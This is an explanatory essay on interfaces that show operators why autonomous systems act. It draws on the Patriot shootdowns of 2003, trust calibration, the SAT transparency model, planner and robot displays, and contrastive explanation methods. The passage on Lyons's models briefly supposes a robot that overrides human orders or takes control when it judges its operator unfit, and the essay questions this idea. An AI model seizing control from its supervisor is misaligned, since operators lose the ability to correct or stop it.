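# Explanation interfaces that show operators why an autonomous system decided as it did

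## What does an explanation interface do, and when is reliance appropriate?

An explanation interface is the part of an autonomous system that shows the people responsible for it what the system decided and why. An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a human directing each step. Air-defence batteries, uncrewed vehicles and ships, and software agents built on language models can all work this way. The interface may draw a planned route on a map, print a line of text, list the factors that most influenced the decision, or show the chosen plan beside the second choice. Operators use this information to decide whether to stop the system, change what it proposes, or let it go ahead.

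That can go very badly, as it did in the 2003 Iraq war, when the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down two friendly aircraft.

### The Patriot shootdowns

Patriot tracks flying objects by radar, sorts them into types and can fire missiles at them. In semi-automatic mode, a person must authorise it to fire, while in automatic mode it fires unless a person halts it. This distinction comes from *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), a memoir by the engineering psychologist who led the Army Research Laboratory's study of the two incidents.

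On 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing both airmen. The Patriot computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), a summary of the British inquiry, the Patriot crew's radar screen showed a symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming directly towards them. They sent an electronic identification friend or foe (IFF) challenge, got no reply, and fired in self-defence. They had about one minute to decide. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, gives less than ten seconds. The two figures may count from different moments, but the British one is probably more reliable because it comes from the inquiry that worked through the witness statements.

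The symbol was based on weaker evidence than the Patriot crew might have supposed. Patriot identified hostile missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of an IFF reply. Its criteria for anti-radiation missiles covered the many kinds available worldwide rather than just those Iraq was known to have, and a Tornado beginning its descent met them. The missing IFF reply was also weak evidence, because the aircraft's IFF had a fault that the aircrew did not know about, and nobody had loaded the battery's codes for Mode 1, the unencrypted IFF mode that all Coalition aircraft used. The inquiry board thought that if the Patriot crew had held fire, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

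A display that listed these reasons (the track was descending, did not respond on the one IFF mode the battery could check, and fitted a very broad category) would have given the crew reason to doubt the classification. Nobody can know whether they would have doubted it with a minute to go and what looked like a missile heading for them. They also lacked other information. Their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The board thought a wider picture of the airspace would probably have helped them recognise a friendly aircraft.

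The second shootdown, in April, went wrong at a different point. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had Patriot units drop their launchers to standby so that the system could stay in automatic mode without firing until someone had taken a second look. According to Hawley, electromagnetic interference then produced a false track, which the system reported as a ballistic missile. The tactical director at the battalion's command post ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He only wanted the batteries to prepare, but they were in automatic mode, in which a ready launcher would engage by itself. He either did not know that or forgot it in the rush. The first available launcher fired. There was no ballistic missile to hit, and the interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18.

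US Central Command's investigation found that operators at two batteries and a command centre all mistook the jet for an incoming Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004). This account differs from Hawley's on what the system was tracking, but in both, people acted on a wrong label. In Hawley's account, the man giving the order also misjudged what the system would do next.

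Central Command found no negligence in the Tornado case. The crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules of engagement, as the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reported. The British board focused on doctrine and training. It found that instructors had taught crews to act fast and trust the system, and had drilled them on generic threats rather than on spotting false alarms. An Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003) also cited training. For twelve years Patriot officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of the skills they needed to track everything else in the air had weakened.

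The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's operating philosophy, protocols, displays and software "a poor match" for the conditions of the war. A largely automatic procedure, with operators trained to trust the software, made sense against a heavy missile attack. But over thirty days the batteries had only nine engagements with ballistic missiles, while friendly aircraft made some 41,000 flights, a ratio the Board rounded to 4,000 friendly for every enemy. With about 60 Patriot units watching, the possible sightings of friendly aircraft ran into the millions, so even a very low rate of misclassification could lead to a shootdown. The Board wanted operators to have more involvement and control, and wanted the software, displays and training changed to allow it.

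The screens were probably not solely to blame. The Board named three other factors alongside the displays. According to Hawley's 2007 report, Major General Michael Vane, who commissioned the Army Research Laboratory's study, worried about an apparent "lack of cognizance" of what the displays were already presenting and about "absolute trust in automation". Adding information to a screen does little to help a crew that does not take in what is already there.

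### Who supervises, and what they have to understand

The Patriot crews were operators. From here on, an operator is someone who supervises an autonomous system while it works and can approve, correct or stop it. The higher echelons are the commanders or managers above operators who authorise the delegation and answer for its results. They include the generals who accepted automatic mode as a way of fighting and the Air Force controllers who later took away Patriot's firing authority. Operators need information to judge one radar track within a minute, while a general needs to know whether the system's tracks deserve belief in general and whether the crews are in a position to tell.

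Supervisory control is work in which a person sets goals, monitors automation and steps in when needed. Hawley describes how engineers added automation to Patriot over 25 years to cope with harder threats, until the crew's main job was to supervise automatic control systems. The Army still trained and tested crews as if they operated the system by hand, and its own board of inquiry criticised the training as rote drill for a job that required judgement. Hawley grew more pessimistic, and by 2017 he thought people were very poor at staying vigilant for long periods and at maintaining the broad understanding they need to intervene sensibly. He wrote that a highly automated system with an ill-prepared crew is in practice a fully automated one.

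That broad picture is called situation awareness, which consists of perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. The psychologist Mica Endsley set out these three parts in a 1995 theory. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, a 2014 US Army Research Laboratory report by Chen, Procci and colleagues, extended the idea from the environment to the machine itself, since an operator has to understand both. Its SAT model sorts the information an operator needs about the machine into plans, reasoning and projected outcomes.

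Transparency, which makes this possible, is how far an interface lets a person understand a system's intent, reasoning, expected results and limits. An explanation is narrower, since it covers only why the system chose one action, and it can be text, a picture or a comparison with alternatives. An interface might clearly show a system's goals and past error rate without ever explaining a decision. It might also give a fluent reason for every decision but leave out how often such decisions turn out wrong. In the Tornado case, an explanation would have listed the grounds for the missile symbol, and a transparent interface would also have shown the known weakness of Patriot's classification.

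### Grounds for trust

In *Trust in Automation*, Lee and See (2004) reviewed the research and concluded that trust guides people's reliance on automation when complexity and unforeseen situations make a complete understanding impractical. They identified three bases for this trust, which Chen and colleagues illustrate with an uncrewed ground vehicle.

Purpose is whether people are using the system for what its designers intended. The operator should know, for example, that the vehicle is currently looking for threats along a route. Process is whether the way the system works suits the task, such as whether its algorithm only watches an area or identifies threats, and up to what distance. Performance is how reliable, predictable and capable the system is, including where it fails. The vehicle may do badly in one kind of terrain and mark threats accurately in another. Lee later proposed that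 an interface should show all three and their history, simplified to avoid overwhelming the operator.

Patriot's crews trusted the system because the Army had taught them to, but they had poor grounds for that trust in its purpose, process or performance. As for purpose, a contractor's engineer told Hawley that the automatic mode's engagement logic came from Safeguard, a 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot worked lower down, in cluttered airspace where misidentification was much more likely. As for process, the criteria for classifying a track as an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include a bomber returning home. Performance had been in question for years because a series of operational tests had indicated that Patriot could misclassify tracks, but Hawley found that this warning had not been incorporated into operator training or procedures.

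Operators need calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches how reliable the system is in the situation at hand. US Patriot units fired in eleven engagements during the war. Nine were successes against ballistic missiles, and the other two were the shootdowns. By that count, the system was right 82 per cent of the time, but its only engagement of a supposed anti-radiation missile killed the Tornado's crew. One case proves little about a rate. Still, the Patriot operators needed to trust the symbol for a ballistic missile much more than the symbol for an anti-radiation missile, so no single level of trust in the system would have served them.

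### Misuse, disuse and the acceptance matrix

Poorly calibrated trust leads to two kinds of failure, which have been known as misuse and disuse since *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley's 1997 survey of how people use automated systems. Misuse is over-reliance, where people stop monitoring properly or lean towards whatever the machine recommends. Disuse is rejecting what the automation could do for them, often after too many false alarms. Lee and See add that people often misuse automation inadvertently, by breaking an assumption on which it depends. The Patriot crews, for example, were relying on software whose operating concept assumed there would be many missiles in the sky.

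After the F/A-18 incident, the Air Force withdrew Patriot's authority to fire without specific permission, even in self-defence. This looks a lot like disuse, this time by higher command. Ballistic missiles often arrive too fast for anyone to ask permission, so the order in effect took Patriot out of the war, even for the work it had done well. Luckily, no more missiles came. The decision is hard to fault, because the people making it had no quick way to tell which of the system's classifications to believe, but it applied to all tracks when the problem was with particular ones.

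Chen and colleagues combine these ideas in a matrix that sets whether the automation is accurate against how the operator responds. The labels in the last column come from signal detection theory, a way of scoring decisions that keeps the two kinds of error separate.

| The system is | The operator | Usage | Trust | Signal detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | accepts | proper use | calibrated | hit |
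| right | overrides or adjusts wrongly | disuse | distrust | miss |
| wrong | overrides and adjusts correctly | proper disuse | calibrated | correct rejection |
| wrong | accepts | misuse | overtrust | false alarm |
| wrong | overrides but adjusts wrongly | error | error | error |

Appropriate reliance means accepting the system's decisions when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong, as in the two "calibrated" rows. Accepting a wrong decision is over-reliance, and rejecting a right one is under-reliance.

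In the matrix, "accepts" includes operators who simply don't intervene, so in a system like Patriot in automatic mode, doing nothing counts as acceptance. The bottom row is needed because an operator may rightly reject the machine's route and then pick a worse one. The labels in the trust column call for some caution because they are based on what operators do, which may not reflect how much they trust the system. People also accept recommendations for other reasons, such as having no time to check them, and Parasuraman and Riley listed mental workload and risk alongside trust among the factors that influence use. Acceptance can also be partial. Lee and See acknowledge that reliance is often a matter of degree, and that treating it as all or nothing makes it easier to discuss.

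Chen and colleagues say that a transparent interface should increase both proper use and proper disuse. Trust should end up high for a perfectly reliable system, moderate for a fairly reliable one and low for a poor one. An interface that lowers people's trust by revealing that a system is unreliable is therefore working as intended.

This is a prediction about well-designed displays, and experiments are needed to test whether it holds for real ones. Showing more information also gives operators more to read and process, according to the same report. But the prediction does imply that developers can't show that explanations helped just by reporting that operators accepted more of the system's proposals once they could see the reasons.

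### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a system proposes eight plans, five right and three wrong. Operator A accepts all eight and is right in five of the eight cases. Operator B sees the reasons for each plan. She accepts four of the five right plans and rejects two of the three wrong ones, so she is right in six of the eight cases.

A accepted all eight plans, while B accepted five, four good and one bad. The display was a failure if judged by acceptance rate, which fell from 100 per cent to 62.5, but a modest success if judged by correct decisions, which rose from five to six. B did better because she rejected mostly bad plans, not simply because she accepted fewer. Someone who accepted five of the eight at random would be right in 4.25 cases on average, which is worse than A.

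Whether B is also the better person to have in charge depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A accepted three wrong plans. B accepted one wrong plan and rejected one right one. If accepting a wrong plan does harm *a* and rejecting a right one does harm *r*, then A's errors do 3*a* in total and B's do *a* + *r*, so B does better as long as *r* is less than 2*a*. In many jobs it will be, because rejecting a good plan means some delay and a second look. In a missile battery it may not be, because a crew that ignores a real anti-radiation missile can be killed, which gave the Army reason to teach crews to act fast.

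### Measuring appropriate reliance

Counting right decisions has a weakness of its own. It mixes what the operator already knew with what the system's advice added. Recent studies therefore ask people to decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after, and look at the cases in which advice and first decision pull apart. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, use two such rates:

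- Relative positive AI reliance (RAIR): of the cases in which the person was wrong at first and the system was right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- Relative positive self-reliance (RSR): of the cases in which the person was right at first and the system was wrong, the share in which the person stayed with the right answer.

An operator with appropriate reliance scores close to 1 on both measures. Suppose A and B each write down what they would do before seeing each plan. Both are right in three of the five cases where the system is right, and in two of the three where it is wrong. Without the system, each would get 5 of the 8 cases right.

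A then accepts every proposal. She corrects both of her mistakes where the system was right, for a RAIR of 2/2, but also abandons both of her correct answers where it was wrong, for an RSR of 0/2. The gains and losses cancel, so her total is again 5 of 8, and one could not tell from it that the system had influenced her. B corrects only one of her two mistakes, for a RAIR of 1/2, but keeps both correct answers against bad advice, for an RSR of 2/2. Together, the two rates show that A needs reasons to doubt the system, while B would benefit from a more convincing case for the plan she wrongly rejected.

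Neither rate counts the eighth case, in which B and the system were both wrong and she accepted the plan. Shared mistakes like this may be the most dangerous in practice, so a study should also report overall accuracy. The procedure is also somewhat artificial. The Tornado crew, for example, started from the computer's label rather than first forming their own view of the track.

Whether reliance is appropriate depends on which of the system's decisions a person accepted. Asking people in a questionnaire how much they trust the system is much easier than tracking those decisions, but it gives only one score for a whole session. That score also can't be interpreted without checking how often the system was right, because high trust suits a reliable system but is a warning sign with a poor one.

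In Nguyen and colleagues' study, two groups reported almost the same trust in the software but relied on it differently. Participants checked alerts from software that detects cyberattacks on drones, and six of the twenty alerts carried a wrong verdict. One group could consult explanations on a dashboard, and the other could ask for them in a chat window. Their average trust ratings were 4.20 and 4.23, respectively. But when the software was wrong and the participants had been right, the dashboard group kept to their answer at a rate of 0.29 and the chat group at 0.11. The size of that gap is uncertain because each group had only nineteen people, the results varied widely, and the significance test covered three conditions together (the third had no explanations).

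## What must an operator be shown to understand an autonomous decision?

In the worked example, Operator B could reject bad plans because she saw the reasons for them. The SAT model divides what an operator must be shown into the system's plans, its reasoning and its projected outcomes.

### Where the three levels come from

Chen and colleagues took the three-part structure from Endsley's theory of situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017), a review for Australia's defence department, illustrates the theory with a military pilot who sees three enemy aircraft close together, works out what this means for their objectives, and projects how likely an attack is.

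SAT also draws on the belief-desire-intention framework, which Rao and Georgeff published in 1995 to describe how software agents decide. A belief is information the system holds about the world, a desire is a goal, and an intention is a goal the system has committed to pursuing. The system updates its beliefs from sensors, messages and inference, then selects a goal and carries out a plan. SAT puts desires and intentions in level 1 and beliefs in level 2.

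Level 1 covers the system's current state, goal, progress and proposed actions. A route drawn on a map is a typical example.

Level 2 covers the reasoning behind those actions and the constraints the system considered, such as fuel, terrain, risk and the trade-offs between alternatives. If a planner sends a distant vehicle to a target when another is much closer, the operator may suspect a mistake until the display shows that the closer vehicle lacks the equipment for the job.

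Level 3 covers predicted consequences, the chance of success, and how uncertain the predictions are. It also includes known limits, such as the possibility that some plans are out of date because the planner's last weather report is very old.

In the Tornado case, the reason the system displayed a missile symbol would have been level 2 information, and the chance that the symbol was wrong would have been level 3. The boundaries between levels are not strict, though, and Chen and colleagues list the system's past performance under both level 2 and level 3.

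In Endsley's theory, each step builds on the one before, so a pilot who has misunderstood the formation can't project much from it. Chen and colleagues instead call their levels different aspects of transparency, and suggest that when time is short, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, without the reasoning.

Bhaskara pointed out in 2017 that nobody had tested this. The main experiments on the two interfaces described below could not test it, because their displays added the levels in order, so no group saw plans and outcomes without reasons. The Tornado case also gives some reason to doubt it. The crew had about a minute, the kind of situation Chen and colleagues had in mind, but a projection that a missile was about to hit the battery would have rested on the same wrong classification as the symbol. Leaving out the reasons is probably safer when the display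 also shows how uncertain the projection is.

### A planner for a mixed fleet

IMPACT, the Intelligent Multi-UxV Planner with Adaptive Collaborative/Control Technologies, was a US Department of Defense project to let one person supervise uncrewed aircraft, ground vehicles and boats guarding a coastal base. The operator calls a "play", or the system suggests one. A play is a template for a common job, such as searching a road. Software then works out which vehicles to send and by what route.

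For their experiments, the researchers built a simpler version that university students could learn, described in *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019). The planner recommended plan A and offered plan B as a slightly worse alternative. In each two-minute trial, the student received reports about weather, sea state or road conditions that the planner did not have. In three trials out of eight, these reports made plan B the better choice, so a student who always accepted the recommendation would have been right five times in eight.

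The second version of the screen had three panels. The first held two maps, one for each plan, showing the vehicles involved. Larger icons meant faster vehicles, a small marker on each icon showed how long the vehicle would take to reach its goal, and a faded icon meant the planner's estimate of the vehicle's capabilities or arrival time was uncertain.

The second panel compared the plans on four scales: time, sensor coverage, fuel endurance and general capability. Each plan appeared as a circle on each scale, and a higher circle meant a better expected result. The scales were ordered from left to right by the weight the planner gave them, and the less important ones were narrower. A hollow circle marked an uncertain prediction. In the first version, each plan had its own pie chart of weights, and people had to compare the charts one after the other.

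The third panel gave the same kinds of information in words. In one example that Bhaskara reproduces, the text states that an aircraft called Hawk is the fastest available and should arrive first, that the length of the search is uncertain, and that the planner assumes the missing man will be found quickly. Stating this assumption may be the most useful part of the screen, because an operator who has just read a report of thick fog can see that it is the one to doubt.

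### A robot that reports through icons

The Autonomous Squad Member is a small ground robot, so far only simulated, that carries supplies for an infantry squad. Its software weighs competing goals, such as finishing the mission quickly and conserving energy, and picks an action such as moving forward, going around an obstacle or seeking cover. It then predicts the action's drawbacks. Soldiers who may come under fire have no time to read three panels, so the designers wanted a display that soldiers could read at a glance.

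The main part of the second version was a strip of icons showing the robot's current goal, its strongest motive and the outcome it predicted. Red squares beside the last icon stood for resources the robot would use up. One solid and one faded square next to a battery symbol meant the robot would certainly lose one level of energy and might lose a second. Icons on a map marked hazards and other events. A larger, fainter area around an icon meant the robot was unsure of the location.

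| SAT level | IMPACT planner, second version | Autonomous Squad Member, second version |
|---|---|---|
| 1: plans | two maps showing the plans and their vehicles | icon for the current goal |
| 2: reasoning | size of vehicle icons; order and width of the scales; written reasons | icon for the strongest motive |
| 3: projected outcomes | time markers on vehicles; height of the circles; written predictions | icon for the predicted outcome, with red squares |
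| 3: uncertainty | faded vehicles; hollow circles; written unknowns and assumptions | faded squares; faint areas around hazards |

As Cha and colleagues acknowledge, the strip showed the robot's strongest motive but not how the robot had weighed it against the others, which the IMPACT screen did show. For a third version, the researchers added a second row of icons showing the evidence or internal factor behind each item in the first row, such as a loud noise or the need to save energy.

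One of their test cases shows why this might matter. The squad drops to the ground to crawl under an obstacle, and the robot's software classifies this as a reaction to incoming fire. The robot then takes evasive action when it should go round the obstacle. If an icon showed only the robot's motive, the action would look sensible to an operator who had not seen the squad go down. An icon showing that the robot had detected soldiers lying down would point the operator towards the mistake, which is how the software interpreted that fact.

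### Two-way transparency

The robot's screen also showed its estimate of what its human teammates were doing. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, call this an initial step towards two-way transparency, in which the system also needs information about the human. They concluded that the original SAT model might not be enough for complex military environments, where conditions keep changing and people and machines share decisions.

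They give the example of a plan that satisfies three constraints. The operator has read an intelligence report that the system can't access and knows that the third constraint no longer matters. Seeing the system's reasoning lets her notice that the plan is worse than it could be. To get a better one, she must also be able to tell the system to ignore that constraint.

The 2014 report said that operators should be able to modify a system's assumptions, but its three levels described only what the machine shows. The extended version, the Dynamic SAT model, also lets the operator respond at each level, by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or supplying information about the likely outcome. To plan well, the system needs information about the operator's intent, constraints and overall objective. Both the system and the operator also need information about who is responsible for which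 task.

The extension also links the levels. In the paper's example, an autonomous vehicle driving to a sign gets stuck in mud. Its prediction has failed, so it adopts the new goal of getting out, which brings new constraints and predictions. A display therefore has to update all three levels together, or the operator may read the reasons for a plan the system has already dropped.

Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues present this as a proposal, and the experiments they review tested information flowing from machine to human. The full IMPACT system let operators revise the planner's constraints and ask for more of its rationale, but the student version did not. Chen and colleagues suggested adding a chat box, which would need either extensive user training or a planner that understood ordinary language well. Language models have since made such a planner much easier to build.

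They also expect two-way communication to help with information overload, since operators could tell the system what they need. That seems plausible, but this also takes work, and a person who supervises a dozen vehicles may not have time to do it for each one.

### Lyons's six models

The teamwork part of the extension owes a lot to J. B. Lyons, whose *Being Transparent About Transparency* (2013) appeared a year before SAT. As Bhaskara summarises it, Lyons divided transparency into six models. Four of them cover what a robot should convey about itself and its surroundings:

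- The intentional model covers why the designers built the robot and how it pursues that purpose. If it can override a human order, for example, the operator should know this and understand when and why it would.
- The task model covers its current goal, progress, capabilities and tendency to make errors.
- The analytical model covers how it reaches decisions. An operator who knows that a robot finds emergencies by combining satellite images with ground sensors will know to be careful once someone has compromised the sensors.
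- The environmental model covers how it senses its surroundings and what it understands about them, such as possible hostility or a time limit.

SAT covers most of this, with goals and progress in level 1, the analysis in level 2, and the tendency to make errors in level 3. Its definition of purpose is narrower, because level 1 includes only the current goal, while Lyons also includes what the designers intended. Patriot's crews could have benefited from knowing where their automatic mode came from. But a system's origins don't change from minute to minute, so operators can learn about them in training, leaving the screen free for other information.

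The other two models concern the human. The teamwork model covers who is responsible for each task and how much autonomy the system currently has. The tactical director lacked or forgot this information when he ordered the launchers to ready before the F/A-18 shootdown. Lyons's list explicitly includes the autonomy setting. SAT's level 3 could also have covered it, with a warning that a ready launcher would fire, but only if the designers had thought to have the system predict the outcome of the director's own order.

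Under the human state model, the robot should convey its understanding of the operator's cognitive, emotional and physical condition. If the robot detects fatigue or distress, it could alert the operator, recommend a higher level of autonomy, or take control when safety requires it. Taking control is hard to reconcile with supervisory control, because the system would be deciding when its supervisor is unfit to supervise. The operator would at least need to see that judgement and be able to reject it.

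### How much is enough?

SAT and Lyons's models list kinds of information but don't specify how much of each an operator needs, or which to drop when there is too little time or attention for all of it. Bhaskara makes this criticism of SAT, whose guidelines suggest what each level could include but not exactly what, or how much, to convey in a given situation.

The levels are also too coarse to determine what an operator must be shown. In one study, a program called RoboLeader recommended changes to a convoy's route. Some participants saw a reason, such as dense fog ahead, and others also saw that the report was an hour old. Both messages are level 2 information, but participants did worse with the longer one when they knew little about the alternative route. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues think the age of the report may have been ambiguous. Level 3 had a similar problem because the first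 experiments on both interfaces introduced predictions and uncertainty together. The researchers had to separate them in later versions to find out what each contributed.

A sensible rule might be to prioritize information the operator can check against knowledge the system lacks. In the IMPACT task, the recommendation was wrong when newer events had made it outdated, so the operator needed to see which facts the plan depended on. The age of a fog report is less useful to an operator who has no other source of information about the fog. Neither SAT nor Lyons's models include such a rule, and it would be difficult to apply when designers can't predict what the operator will know.

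### Does each domain need its own content?

Bhaskara calls SAT a good starting point, but says researchers still have to work out which information helps operators and in what contexts. A general model may therefore not help designers much in deciding what to put on a particular screen. The two interfaces give some support to that worry. In IMPACT, Level 2 meant vehicle speeds and planning weights. In the first version of the robot's screen, it meant rings on a map around enemy fire, rough terrain and jammed communications, and in the second version it meant a single motive.

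In ecological interface design, a method that Rasmussen and Vicente developed from the late 1980s, designers identify what constrains the work and build the display around those constraints. A display for a petrochemical plant grouped its information into physical, functional and task content, while an Army command display showed ammunition, weapon types and vehicle speeds. A designer who knows only that the screen needs "reasoning" still has to do this analysis.

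SAT's proponents largely accept the point. The 2014 report called for tests in several domains to see whether results depended on context. Cha and colleagues say that displays must reflect the constraints of the mission, that no mission has a perfect solution, and that designers have a lot of latitude. They used ecological interface design themselves for the robot's icons. In their view, SAT supplies the questions a display should answer, and the domain determines the answers. This defence is reasonable, but it makes SAT more of a checklist than a theory, since almost any display of relevant facts can be made to fit it.

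Information about uncertainty helped participants in IMPACT, who chose between two plans, but added little for those monitoring the squad robot, who mainly watched what it did and answered questions about it. Cha and colleagues attribute this difference to the robot operator's need for rapid decisions. They may be right, but they offered this explanation after seeing the results, and the tasks differed in more than speed. A better test would give people the same planner with short and long deadlines, and would include a screen that showed only plans and projected outcomes.

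## How does a system produce the reasons it displays?

The IMPACT screen could show how the planner weighed time against fuel because the planner used explicit weights, which the interface only had to display. A neural network that steers a vehicle from camera images contains millions of numbers, but none is labeled as the weight for a factor such as fuel, so anyone who wants to display the network's reasons has to construct them.

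### Agents that follow rules and goals

Reasons are easiest to find in a program that follows written rules. When the program applies a rule, such as one for labelling a radar track as a missile, the interface can show the rule and the facts that triggered it. Expert systems, which apply rules written by specialists, explained their conclusions this way in the 1970s, often by showing a whole chain of rules (Krarup, Krivic and colleagues, 2021, *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*).

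Belief-desire-intention (BDI) agents are only slightly harder to explain. Their designers write down the goals, the ways of achieving each goal and the conditions each way requires. Together these form a tree with goals at the top and actions at the bottom. *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* (Winikoff, 2026) uses the example of an agent that fetches coffee. The agent can go to the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's, to Ann's office if Ann is in, or to a shop with better coffee if it has money. It takes its own card and gets coffee from the kitchen.

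To explain why the agent took its own card, an algorithm starts at that action and climbs the tree, collecting the goals above the action and the conditions that had to hold. At each fork, it also looks at the options the agent did not take. If an option was unavailable, the algorithm adds the missing condition to the explanation. If it was available, the algorithm adds that the agent preferred something else. The resulting explanation has six items: the agent wanted kitchen coffee, it had its own card, a staff card was available, Ann was not in her office, the agent preferred its own card to a colleague's, and it preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

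Most of this is useless to someone who only wonders why the agent didn't borrow a card. That person needs a contrastive explanation, which explains why the system chose one action instead of a named alternative. The algorithm finds the point where the two actions branch and drops everything above it, because the wish for kitchen coffee and Ann's absence apply equally to both. The two remaining items are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred this card to a colleague's. If the person doesn't name an alternative, the algorithm considers every action that could have replaced the chosen one and keeps any item that matters to at least one of them.

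Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees to measure how much shorter contrastive explanations were than full ones. Once the full explanations passed about ten items, the median length of the contrastive ones stayed roughly the same.

He then tested both kinds of explanation on people he recruited online. After he removed those who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent trust ratings, 104 were left. They read about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. One group saw the machine's action and a full explanation, another saw the action and a contrastive explanation, and a third saw no explanation.

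People who read contrastive explanations trusted both machines more than people who read full ones. On a five-point scale, median trust in the robot was 3.5 with contrastive explanations and 3.0 with full ones. For the drone, the medians were 3.67 and 3.17, a difference that only just reached statistical significance. In two of the three drone situations, the full explanation also wrongly described the drone's task as guiding a rescuer when it was delivering supplies, which may have lowered trust. The contrastive group was more confident that the machine had acted correctly in two of the six situations, but it did not rate its explanations any better.

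Neither kind of explanation produced more trust than giving no explanation. In two situations, people who read the full explanation were less sure that the machine had done the right thing than people who read none. Winikoff suggests that overly long or complex explanations may lower confidence.

All participants also compared the two versions directly. They preferred the contrastive explanation in two situations and the full one in two others, and had no clear preference in the rest. In both situations where they preferred the full version, the contrastive one left out a relevant fact. In one, the robot flipped a pancake with a spatula and gave the reason "because I have a spatula". The algorithm had compared this with tossing the pancake, so it left out the fact that the first side was ready. In the other, a drone with a low battery headed for a charging station, and its contrastive explanation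 was that it had not yet reached the station. The algorithm had compared flying there with starting to charge, so it left out the low battery, which is surely what most people would want to know about. Winikoff recommends letting the user name the alternative.

The machine acted sensibly in every situation, so higher trust was an improvement. The study cannot show whether contrastive explanations would also help people reject a bad decision.

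Tracing the tree also has limits that better wording won't fix. The operator learns that the agent believed Ann was out, but not what that belief was based on or whether it was true. The preferences may not be very informative either. In the basic version, if the agent went to the kitchen when the shop was an option, the algorithm infers that it preferred the kitchen. Designers can add the values behind such preferences to the tree, for example that kitchen coffee is free, but they have to write them all down.

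### Planners and the operator's alternative

A BDI agent chooses among methods its designers wrote, while a planner builds its own sequence of actions. The planner uses a model of what each action requires, what it changes, and how much time or other resources it uses. A particular step is in the plan because the whole sequence reached the goal with fewer resources than the other sequences the planner tried, not because a rule prescribed that step.

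Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people three plans and collected their questions. Of the 168 questions, 157 began with "why", and 151 asked, at least implicitly, why the plan did one thing rather than another. Their method answers such questions by trying out the alternative. The software turns the question into a constraint, adds it to the planning problem, plans again and shows the new plan beside the original.

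In one warehouse example, two robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets between six shelves arranged in a ring. The plan has Jerry carry a pallet from shelf 3 to shelf 6 through shelves 4 and 5. If the operator asks why Jerry goes from shelf 4 to shelf 5 at all, the software forbids that move and plans again. Jerry's original route takes 9 units of time, while the route through shelves 2 and 1 takes 16. The planner may find something faster than the longer route, such as giving the job to Tom, but it can't beat the original plan, which was already the fastest possible.

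An operator's question can also uncover a better plan. Planners often return the best plan they can find in the time available, so a better one may exist. When Krarup and colleagues imposed random constraints on harder problems, many of the new plans were better than the originals, sometimes because a constraint kept the planner from searching in the wrong place.

The answers usually came quickly, with a median extra planning time of under four seconds on each problem tested. But the planner failed to find a plan within the time limit, usually three minutes, for 86 of 840 constrained problems. The failure rate was highest for questions about why an action was in the plan at all, where the planner has to find a plan without that action. It failed on 30 of 120 of these, compared with 56 of the other 720. This was also the kind of question people asked most often, 75 times out of 168. When no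 new plan appears, the operator can't tell whether her alternative is impossible or the planner ran out of time.

In a second study, 20 volunteers used the tool on the warehouse plan. Ten saw the differences between the two plans in colour, with the costs highlighted, and their median satisfaction was 4 out of 5. The other ten saw only the two plans, and their median was 3. Some of those who saw the differences still wanted, reasonably, to know the logic behind an action, because a comparison shows what the alternative would lead to but leaves people to work out why. Putting the comparison into words might help a little. *Ontological foundations for contrastive explanatory narration of robot plans* (2025) proposes an algorithm that narrates only the differences between two plans, which also takes less time to communicate.

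The alternative has to be something the robot could physically do, as *Causal-based approaches to explain and learn from self-extension* (2026), a review of explanation in robotics, points out. The operator must also be able to express it in the planner's vocabulary. If the model has no term for a wet floor, she can forbid the route across it but can't ask what difference the water makes. A more serious problem is that both plans come from the same model, so if it has the wrong travel time between two shelves, the comparison will contain the same error and nothing on the screen will reveal it.

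### Correcting the operator's model of the task

Sometimes an operator objects to a plan because she and the planner have different information about the task. The software could then tell her what she is missing. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) describes a method for this and illustrates it with Fetch, a one-armed mobile robot.

The Fetch robot has to tuck its arm and lower its torso before it drives, or it may topple over. So to move a block, it picks the block up, tucks its arm, drives and puts the block down. A person who doesn't know about the danger expects only the other three steps and sees the tuck as a waste of time.

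Model reconciliation starts from two models, the planner's own, *M*ᴿ, and an estimate of the person's, *M*ᴴ. Let *C*(π, *M*) be the cost of plan π according to model *M*, and *C*\*(*M*) the cost of the cheapest plan according to that model. The planner's plan is the cheapest by its own model but not by the person's:

*C*(π, *M*ᴿ) = *C*\*(*M*ᴿ), but *C*(π, *M*ᴴ) > *C*\*(*M*ᴴ)

The software searches for the smallest set of corrections that turns *M*ᴴ into a model *M*′ in which *C*(π, *M*′) = *C*\*(*M*′). Someone who accepted those corrections would also judge π to be the best plan. The explanation consists of the corrections and leaves out what the two models already share and any differences that don't matter to the plan.

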